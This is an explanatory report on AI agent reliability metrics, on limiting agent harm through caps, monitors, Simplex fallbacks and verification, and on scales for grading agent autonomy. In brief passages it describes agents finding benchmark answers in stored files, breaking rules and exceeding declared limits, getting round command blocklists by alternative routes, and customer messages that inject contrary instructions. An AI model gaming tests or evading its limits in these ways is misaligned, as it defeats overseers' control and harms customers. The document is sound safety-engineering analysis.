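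Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, questions how much the impossibility result matters. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and he warns that a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His view that reliability can sometimes be quantified fits the table above, where only the last row's error rate cannot be shown before deployment.

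Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't establish a low enough bound on the failure rate for avionics, but he relies on two other protections. Something outside the software may keep a failure from causing an accident, and engineers correct the software after it fails. Suppose a program has five dangerous faults and engineers permanently remove each one the first time it causes a failure. The fleet can then have at most five such failures over its life, and if one in ten leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.5. This argument resembles Christiano's definition of low stakes, and like that definition it offers little assurance if the first failure is a disaster.

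### How reliable are AI agents?

AI agents fail far more often than one time in a billion, so a few hundred tasks are enough to reveal their failures. But the usual test score, the share of tasks an agent completes, leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the rest by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

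Each agent attempted every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the researchers could control it. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20% per call, and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had another language model look for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores:

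| Dimension | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
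| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score (combines the two above) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that completed 27.6% of the tasks scored 0.76 for reliability, and one that completed 80.0% scored 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

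The comparison partly reflects the scale's design, which was meant to keep reliability independent of accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time gets full marks for consistent outcomes, so bad agents start with a fairly high score and have less room to improve. The individual metrics are more informative than the average.

Outcome consistency is the clearest of them. If an agent completes a task in a share $s$ of its runs, that task scores

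$$(2s - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's overall score is the average over all the tasks.

A task that the agent completes in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five give $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. Now take two agents that both complete 60% of their runs on ten refund requests. One always gets the same six right and scores 1. The other gets each request right three times out of five and scores 0.04. The owner of the consistent agent can find out which six requests it handles and give it only those, while the owner of the other can't rely on it for any of them. (An early version of the paper gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The researchers corrected the formula after readers spotted the mistake.)

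The most accurate agent scored 0.85, meaning its results differed between runs on roughly 16% to 23% of the tasks. The lowest score was 0.55, meaning results differed on about half the tasks or more. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents also tended to choose similar actions each time but carry them out in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

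Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. But an agent that completes 80% of its tasks could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% every time, which would not help its owner decide which results to check. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so a company that wants its system to pass doubtful cases to a clerk would gain very little from that agent's stated confidence.

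Most agents were robust when a tool timed out or returned an error, but, oddly, some did noticeably worse when a user phrased the same request differently.

The researchers report safety separately and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, an agent that caused a disaster in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 points, and slightly better calibration would offset that loss. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were mild. The most common was a wrong charge or refund.

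Even a perfect safety score would not show that serious violations are rare. Five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks give 130 runs. If none contained a violation, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at 2.3%. Runs of the same task are not independent, so the true bound is higher and could be close to 11%. The consistency scores also rest on only five runs per task. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five and looking perfectly consistent.

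The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. A language model judged safety. Setting the randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Agents could also sometimes find the GAIA answers in a stored file or on public websites, and the team had to block these routes for the final version.

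Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will follow from accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. They agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving to harder ones.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR's measurements of how long a task an agent can complete support the same conclusion. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few days later, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. That lead disappeared at an 80% success rate, where the estimates were 32 minutes for the OpenAI model and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

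For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%. This gap is wider than the four- to sixfold gap in METR's original study. Newer models have reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

Most headlines quote the 50% figure, and it gives very little information about higher success rates. The table compares two ways of extending the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. One assumes the same risk of failure in every minute of work. The other uses the type of curve that METR fits, drawn through its figures for 50% and 80%:

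| Success rate | Constant risk per minute | Curve through METR's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The curves agree exactly at 50% and differ by a factor of nearly 40 at 99%. Nobody has the data to check either 99% figure, so neither is a forecast. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and an agent that completed all of them would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1.8%. Some apparent failures on such a suite may also be faults in the tasks, which matters far more at 99% than at 50%. A company that needs 99% success on its own refund requests has to test the agent on those requests, and the agent must handle about 300 independent ones without an error.

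## How does restricting a system's actions limit harm, and where does it fail?

Engineers can often make a system's serious mistakes impossible, or at least small, even though testing can't show that such mistakes are very rare. If a refund agent's payment software refuses any amount over $200, a mistaken $200,000 refund won't go through, so the company doesn't need to know whether the agent would approve it once in 80 cases or once in 80,000.

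### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is to remove an action. An agent that only drafts refunds needs no access to the payment system. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, giving a person or program only the access its job requires. EngX, an online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, advises starting with least privilege because access determines the worst plausible outcome.

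If the system needs the action, engineers can cap its size. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the usual formula for a machine whose commands $u$ should stay between −1 and 1:

$$\max(-1, \min(1, u)).$$

A command of 5 comes out as 1, and a command of 0.3 passes through unchanged. A cap on size does not limit how often the system repeats an error, so engineers usually also cap the rate. The two caps and the time it takes to stop the system together limit the total loss:

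$$\text{total loss} \le \text{largest action} \times \text{actions per hour} \times \text{hours until someone stops it}.$$

With a cap of $200 per refund and 30 refunds an hour, a fault that runs for eight hours costs at most $48,000. This is Christiano's product $\rho k$ again, except that $k$ now counts the decisions made before somebody stops the system, rather than before retraining.

A *precondition* is something that must be true before the system may act. The payment software might check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that nobody has already refunded it. These checks catch wrong refunds that are too small for the cap to stop.

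An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is allowed to work, such as motorways in dry weather for a self-driving car. Hsu and colleagues apply the idea to agents in banks, where the domain includes the use case, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction. They want an agent to recognise a request from outside its domain and then halt, refuse or pass it on. An agent for market research, for example, should refuse to do anything about a margin call (a broker's demand that a client put up more money). Recognising such a request is harder than checking a car's speed or position, which a sensor can measure. The agent has to decide whether a request counts as market research using the same model whose judgement is in doubt. The limit is more reliable if separate software enforces it, for instance by blocking all access to client accounts.

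The last kind is an independent monitor that switches the system to a fallback when a check fails. It can leave the system much more freedom because it intervenes only when danger is close, but it is the hardest kind to design.

### A trading system without caps

On 1 August 2012, an error in conventional software caused the US broker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the incident in a 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

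Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

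Knight had limits, but none could stop the router. A limit on prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

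Either of two simple caps would have prevented most of the loss. A volume cap would have blocked the router from sending more shares than the customer had ordered. An exposure cap would have limited the total position Knight could build up. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion, so its position grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. An enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. Orders already on their way to the exchanges would have taken the position over the limit, but it would still have been a tiny fraction of the $6.65 billion total.

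Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In a press release from the SEC (2013), the enforcement official Daniel Hawke argued that brokers must ask what would happen if any component of any of their systems malfunctioned.

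### Choosing what to restrict

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a systematic way of asking it, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts first decide which accidents and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which sends commands to something and receives information back. For each command, or *control action*, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller

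- gives it,
- doesn't give it,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Suppose a hospital pump delivers a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and software decides when to infuse it:

| The control action "infuse" | Possible hazard | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The patient's pressure is already high, or the rate is too fast | Require a recent pressure reading and cap the rate |
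| Not given | The pressure falls and nothing raises it | Sound an alarm and let a nurse start the pump by hand |
| Given at the wrong time | The drug starts after the patient has collapsed, or before an earlier dose has worn off | Set a deadline for starting and a minimum gap between doses |
| Applied for the wrong duration | The syringe runs out early, or the infusion continues after the patient recovers | Warn before the syringe is empty and cap the total dose |

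The pump's hard limit of 20 millilitres an hour addresses only half of the first row. Knight's error belongs in the last row because the router kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones.

After identifying the hazards, the analysts look for ways each could arise. For example, a pressure sensor might slip off the patient's arm, and the software might keep infusing based on an old reading. The method needs no failure probability, which makes it useful for learned components, and it also finds hazards that arise when every part works as designed. But the analysts still have to think of the right scenarios, and they need a list of control actions short enough to work through.

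The table also shows that restrictions can't prevent every hazard. If the danger is that the drug doesn't flow, taking options away from the software won't help, and something else has to act.

### Monitors and fallbacks

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches a controller that nobody has proved safe and overrides it when necessary. The controller in this case was the pilot, but the same arrangement works when the controller is a neural network.

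The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. An advanced controller does the normal work, a simpler baseline controller can keep the system safe, and a decision module chooses between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, so the system stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. They don't have to repeat the certification when they replace the advanced controller, which is a big advantage for AI because a new model can make earlier test results obsolete.

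The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which a controller can still keep the system safe. The decision module has to switch while the system is in the smaller set.

For a warehouse robot driving towards a wall, the calculation is short. If the robot moves at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $b$ and checks its position every $\Delta t$ seconds, the decision module must take over when the distance to the wall is no more than

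$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\,\Delta t.$$

At 2 metres a second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and ten checks a second, the decision module takes over when the robot is 2.2 metres from the wall. If a wet floor halves the braking, the module still takes over at that distance, and the robot hits the wall at more than 1.3 metres a second, even though every component worked as designed.

The system is therefore guaranteed to stay safe, whatever the advanced controller does, only if the model of the environment is accurate, including the brakes, sensors and delays, and the system starts in a state the fallback can handle. Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming a wet floor, but the robot must then brake 4.2 metres from every wall.

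*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The shield also works during training, so the learner doesn't have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them.

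Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by treating safety as a game. The environment may make any move that the model allows, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield permits only actions from which the system can still avoid losing. Suppose a learner fills a 100-litre tank through a valve that lets in 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. At 95 litres the tank has not overflowed, but opening the valve would bring the total to at least 101. The shield therefore blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres, and does not otherwise restrict it.

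The model behind a shield can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do. If higher water pressure can double the flow, a shield designed for 2 litres a second will let the tank overflow. A shield designed for 4 litres a second is safe, but it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 88 litres, even at normal pressure. Engineers can find such worst cases for tanks and brakes, but this is much harder for an agent that sends emails, because nobody has a reliable model of everything the recipients might do.

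### What a proof about five outputs covers

If a system has few enough outputs, engineers can sometimes prove things about the neural network itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. An early version looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the usual aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds, and gives every advisory a score. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

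Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program that checks such networks. Because the networks have only five outputs, a safety property can be stated as a comparison of scores. "Never report clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead" means that clear of conflict never has the lowest score for such inputs. The program searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Earlier testing with 1.5 million simulated encounters could not show this, because infinitely many possible inputs lie between the tested ones.

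The small output set made the properties easy to state, but the networks also had to be small for the program to check them. Each network has 300 units that either pass on a value or output zero, so a naive search might have to consider $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Even so, the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing:

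| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The score for clear of conflict stays below a set limit if the intruder is far away and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Clear of conflict never has the worst score in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| The network never reports clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
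| The network behaves consistently in a particular region (four properties, one network each) | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the network advises only "weak left" or clear of conflict | False for the one network tested |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. They planned to correct the last result, a real disagreement with the original table, by retraining. The proofs also have a small gap because the program rounded numbers, with no full guarantee that the rounding did not affect the results.

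Verification tools have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the ten properties but allows about two minutes for each check, while some of the original checks took days. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size, and that a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

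None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other, because each concerns a single advisory, and avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the advisories and the aircraft's motion together. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They started from every position in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other and calculated backwards, second by second, to see whether the system could have led the aircraft there. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any failures on the original networks.

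The search found real failures within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. When Bak and Tran ran random simulations, about one in 88,000 ended in a near-collision if the two aircraft started at the same altitude. If they started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million, so few test programmes would find those failures.

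Bak and Tran then restricted the operating conditions to aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the system avoids every near-collision in that range. The proof relies on the same assumptions and holds only if the software rounds its inputs to the grid. At 964 feet per second, just below the range, they found another failure in the original networks. A thousand feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof covers only speeds that most unmanned aircraft could never reach.

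Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead correct the network's errors, using simplified open-source versions of the system. They compare the network's output with the original table at every grid point and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the software checks this list of corrections first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. In their best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the points, so the list is short enough for the whole system to fit on current aircraft hardware. The result matches the table at every grid point. The method requires an existing table of answers, and it reproduces any mistakes in that table.

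### Where restrictions fail

Restrictions can cause harm by preventing a necessary action. In another failure that Bak and Tran describe, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but too late to avoid a near-collision. They suggest increasing the range or adding a sixth output, "do not turn". At present, "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to turn into danger, and the system cannot tell it to fly straight on, so a larger set of actions might be safer here.

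Fallbacks can fail in the same way. Stopping is a sensible fallback for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a level crossing. An agent that freezes all payments when it is unsure may prevent fraud but also leave staff unpaid. Doing nothing is a safe default only if the "not given" row of the STPA table lists no serious hazards.

Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. An agent that can both read server logs and send email can leak the logs, and an agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment can send $50,000 in 50 payments. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of agents, where one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent can do all of this, so reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss the problem.

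Checking every combination of actions soon becomes impractical. With 12 permitted actions, there are 248,832 different sequences of five steps, even before counting different recipients and amounts. Limiting totals and flows of information is more practical. The payment system can cap the sum paid to each recipient per day, and the email system can block outside messages for the rest of a session once the agent has opened a confidential file. These rules need software that tracks what the agent has already done.

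General-purpose tools are harder to restrict. A command line appears on a list of tools as one item, "run a command", but an agent can use it to do anything its account has permission to do, such as deleting files, installing programs, copying data to another computer or writing new tools. Reid and colleagues note that developers can also let agents operate a computer's graphical interface, which has much the same effect. Hsu and colleagues report that some banks' agent platforms choose tools separately for each session, so there may be no fixed list to review.

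Blocking dangerous commands by name doesn't solve this. If the software blocks the delete command, an agent can still overwrite a file with an empty one, or write a short program that deletes it. The agent may do this without trying to evade the rule, just because its first method failed. A list of allowed commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but an agent can get around it in the same way if it includes anything that can run a program.

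Finally, some restrictions exist only as instructions. "Never refund more than $200" in an agent's prompt makes a large refund less likely but not impossible, and a customer's message may contain instructions that contradict it. Agents broke rules in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and deployed agents have exceeded limits their owners declared. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to make forbidden actions unavailable in software, not just prohibit them by policy. They also warn that a policy may call for read-only access while the agent's login still allows it to make changes. Knight's $2 million limit was also written down but could not block an order.

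Instructions are still worth giving because they may prevent errors that a cap can't, such as a rude reply to a customer. But an estimate of the worst that can happen should be based only on enforced limits.

### What restrictions cost

Every restriction also blocks some correct actions, and how much this matters depends on how often the system needs them. Suppose a company handles 10,000 refunds a month, 4% of them are above $200, and having a clerk handle one costs $5. A $200 cap is well worth its cost, because it sends 400 cases to clerks for $2,000 a month and reduces the agent's largest possible single error from $200,000 to $200. Lowering the cap to $20 is probably not worthwhile. If 60% of refunds are above $20, it would cost $30,000 a month and reduce the largest error by only another $180.

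Restricting a system's actions sacrifices little usefulness when the dangerous actions are rare and easy to recognise. When safe and dangerous actions look alike, a restriction has to block many of both. The speed limit in Bak and Tran's proof is an extreme case because it removes nearly all of the usefulness along with the danger.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) acknowledges that the fallback, called the baseline controller, may keep the system safe but reduce its performance. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that under the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in control forever once it takes over, so a single false alarm permanently removes the benefit of the advanced controller. Their version can return control to the advanced controller, a neural network, which it retrains to make fewer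 unsafe choices.

Sudden switches between controllers can also cause problems. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs to avoid abrupt changes. But the average of two safe commands may not be safe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands would send the vehicle straight into the tree.

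EngX suggests that when something goes wrong, an office agent should stop sending and updating but continue to summarise and draft, while people take over the tasks it has stopped doing. EngX also recommends practising this handover. Such practice might have helped Knight's staff, who had no procedure for such an incident and tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

The command line is the hardest case, because the ability to run almost any command makes an agent both useful and hard to restrict. It often makes more sense to restrict the agent's surroundings than its commands. Confining a coding agent to a copy of the company's software, without internet access or passwords for live systems, does little to hinder it while it writes and tests code. The restriction starts to matter when somebody wants to use the code, and the company can then concentrate its checks on one action,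 copying the new code into the live system.

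## How are the actions of AI agents graded?

A company that wants to restrict an AI agent has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it should never take. Researchers and companies have proposed several scales to help. Some measure how independently the agent works, and others grade the actions themselves.

### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

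| User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Acts only when the user calls on it |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, who can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| Approver | Works alone and asks only when it is stuck or needs permission |
| Observer | Works entirely alone while the user watches |

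*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a four-degree scale of autonomy from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. At the first degree, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. The OECD (2022) places a credit-scoring system, one of its examples, at the third degree.

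Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the model's capability. An agent that can write code and browse the web may still have to consult its user before every step. The researchers also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools.

Neither scale measures what an action does once the agent has taken it. Suppose an agent sends refunds, and its owner adds a rule that a clerk must approve each one. The agent moves from the observer level to the approver level, and wrong refunds probably become rarer. But if the clerk approves a wrong one, the money is just as hard to get back as before. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) makes the general point that reversibility depends on the tool and how difficult it is in practice to roll back the action, regardless of who authorised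 it.

A scale of autonomy can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. The log reader described earlier would score higher than the assistant that drafts bank transfers for approval, although the log reader can do less harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That makes sense for two agents with the same tools, but here it would put stricter controls on the less harmful agent.

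### Grading the actions themselves

Hsu and colleagues sort what agents do in financial services into twelve classes, with reversibility as the organising variable:

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyse | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write an email for someone else to send | Fully reversible |
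| 4. Recommend | Suggest which cases to escalate | Fully reversible |
| 5. Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| 6. Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| 9. Move funds | Release a payment | Irreversible |
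| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
| 12. Delegate | Create another agent | Amplifies risk |

The order does not strictly follow reversibility. Notifying a customer is harder to reverse than trading within a cancellation window but ranks below it, presumably because a bad trade can cost more. The last two classes rank highest because they can expand what the agent can do. An administrator can usually reverse a permission change, but that doesn't undo what somebody did with the permission in the meantime.

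The owner of each agent states which classes of action are permitted and which are prohibited. An agent that prepares refunds for a clerk might be permitted classes 1 to 4. Testers can then check this statement against the agent's actual access. If the agent's login also allows payments, the statement is false, even if the agent has never made one. Adding a more consequential class normally invalidates the earlier evidence, so the owner has to assess the agent again. Boeing's certification of MCAS lacked an effective rule of this kind when the system's range of movement grew.

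Safin and Balta use five levels of agency, separate from five levels of autonomy that they adapt from Feng and colleagues. Agents at the lowest agency level only work on text they are given. Agents at the second level run local tools, those at the third read outside sources, and those at the fourth make changes that are easy to undo. Agents at the top level make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

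They argue that the two scales constrain each other. When an agent has more autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so the owner should allow it fewer consequential actions. They draw this trade-off as a set of curves, which are a sketch and not based on measurements. One of their recommendations is *write staging*. For example, if the agent saves a refund as a pending record that a clerk can amend, its agency drops from level 5 to level 4, and the owner may be able to allow it more autonomy.

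 Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a rule for AI that writes, defends and attacks software. It considers five properties of an action:

- *consequence*, or how severe the harm is if the action is wrong,
- *reversibility*, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it,
- *time-criticality*, which compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review,
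- *verifiability*, or whether an independent check exists, and
- *adversarial exposure*, or whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

These set the highest level of autonomy the action may have:

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Easy to undo, low consequence, independently checkable and not exposed to attackers |
| Bounded autonomy, within limits set in advance | Easy to undo or to check, with no time for human review, or only one condition for full autonomy is missing |
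| Approval of each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for an informed review |
| Advice only | Hard to check, and either high consequence or exposed to attackers |

People always make a few of the decisions, such as whether to change the limits or retrain the model. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that somebody can undo is only a setback. For example, disconnecting a live server from the network qualifies for bounded autonomy if the company has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person has to approve each disconnection. Canada's government also uses reversibility to grade automated decisions.

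A second AI model counts as an independent check only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the agent's own, the ratio is 4, and the check is worth much less than its test results suggest.

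The rule can assign the same action to two levels. An action that is hard to undo but low-stakes, checkable and safe from attackers qualifies for bounded autonomy, because it lacks only one condition for full autonomy. It also requires approval each time, because it is hard to undo. Ghanem elsewhere limits bounded autonomy to reversible actions, so such an action is probably meant to require approval.

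*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades a whole system. Reviewers first assess what the system can technically do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then choose an *allowed autonomy level* at which the company finds the risk acceptable. At level 1 a person calls on the agent for single tasks, at level 2 the agent only advises, and at level 3 it acts under supervision. At level 4 it pursues goals within fixed constraints, and at level 5 it runs operations under policies set in advance.

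One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this at level 4, but the company runs it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at level 3, but it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

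Zheng and colleagues limit an agent's level of autonomy to what the organisation is prepared to answer for. This gives managers a reason to be cautious, but it works less well when the losses fall on other people, such as misdiagnosed patients who never make a claim.

### One refund agent under four schemes

Suppose an agent reads customers' accounts, saves draft refunds for a clerk and sends payments. Software can compare each refund with the original order, but customers write the requests, so a dishonest one can try to influence the agent. Applying the definitions takes some judgement, but gives roughly these grades:

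| Action | Hsu and colleagues | Safin and Balta, agency | Ghanem, highest level | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an account | Class 1 of 12 | Level 3 of 5 | Full autonomy | Level 2 of 5 |
| Saves a draft refund | Class 3 | Level 4 | Bounded autonomy | Level 2 |
| Sends a payment | Class 9 | Level 5 | Approval of each payment | Level 3 with approval, level 4 without |

All four are strictest about the payment, but they disagree about drafts. Hsu and colleagues treat a draft as fully reversible. Safin and Balta put a draft that appears only on the clerk's screen at level 1, but one that the agent saves in the company's records at level 4. Their distinction is useful because other software may act on the saved record. If a nightly program pays every pending refund, saving a draft has the same effect as sending a payment.

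They also treat the amount differently. A payment is in class 9 whether it is for $20 or $200,000. Ghanem's rule considers the consequence, but it still requires approval for a $20 payment because the payment is hard to undo. By the earlier calculation, a $2 check on a $20 refund saves money only if the agent is wrong more than 12.5% of the time, so the rule could require many checks that cost more than they save.

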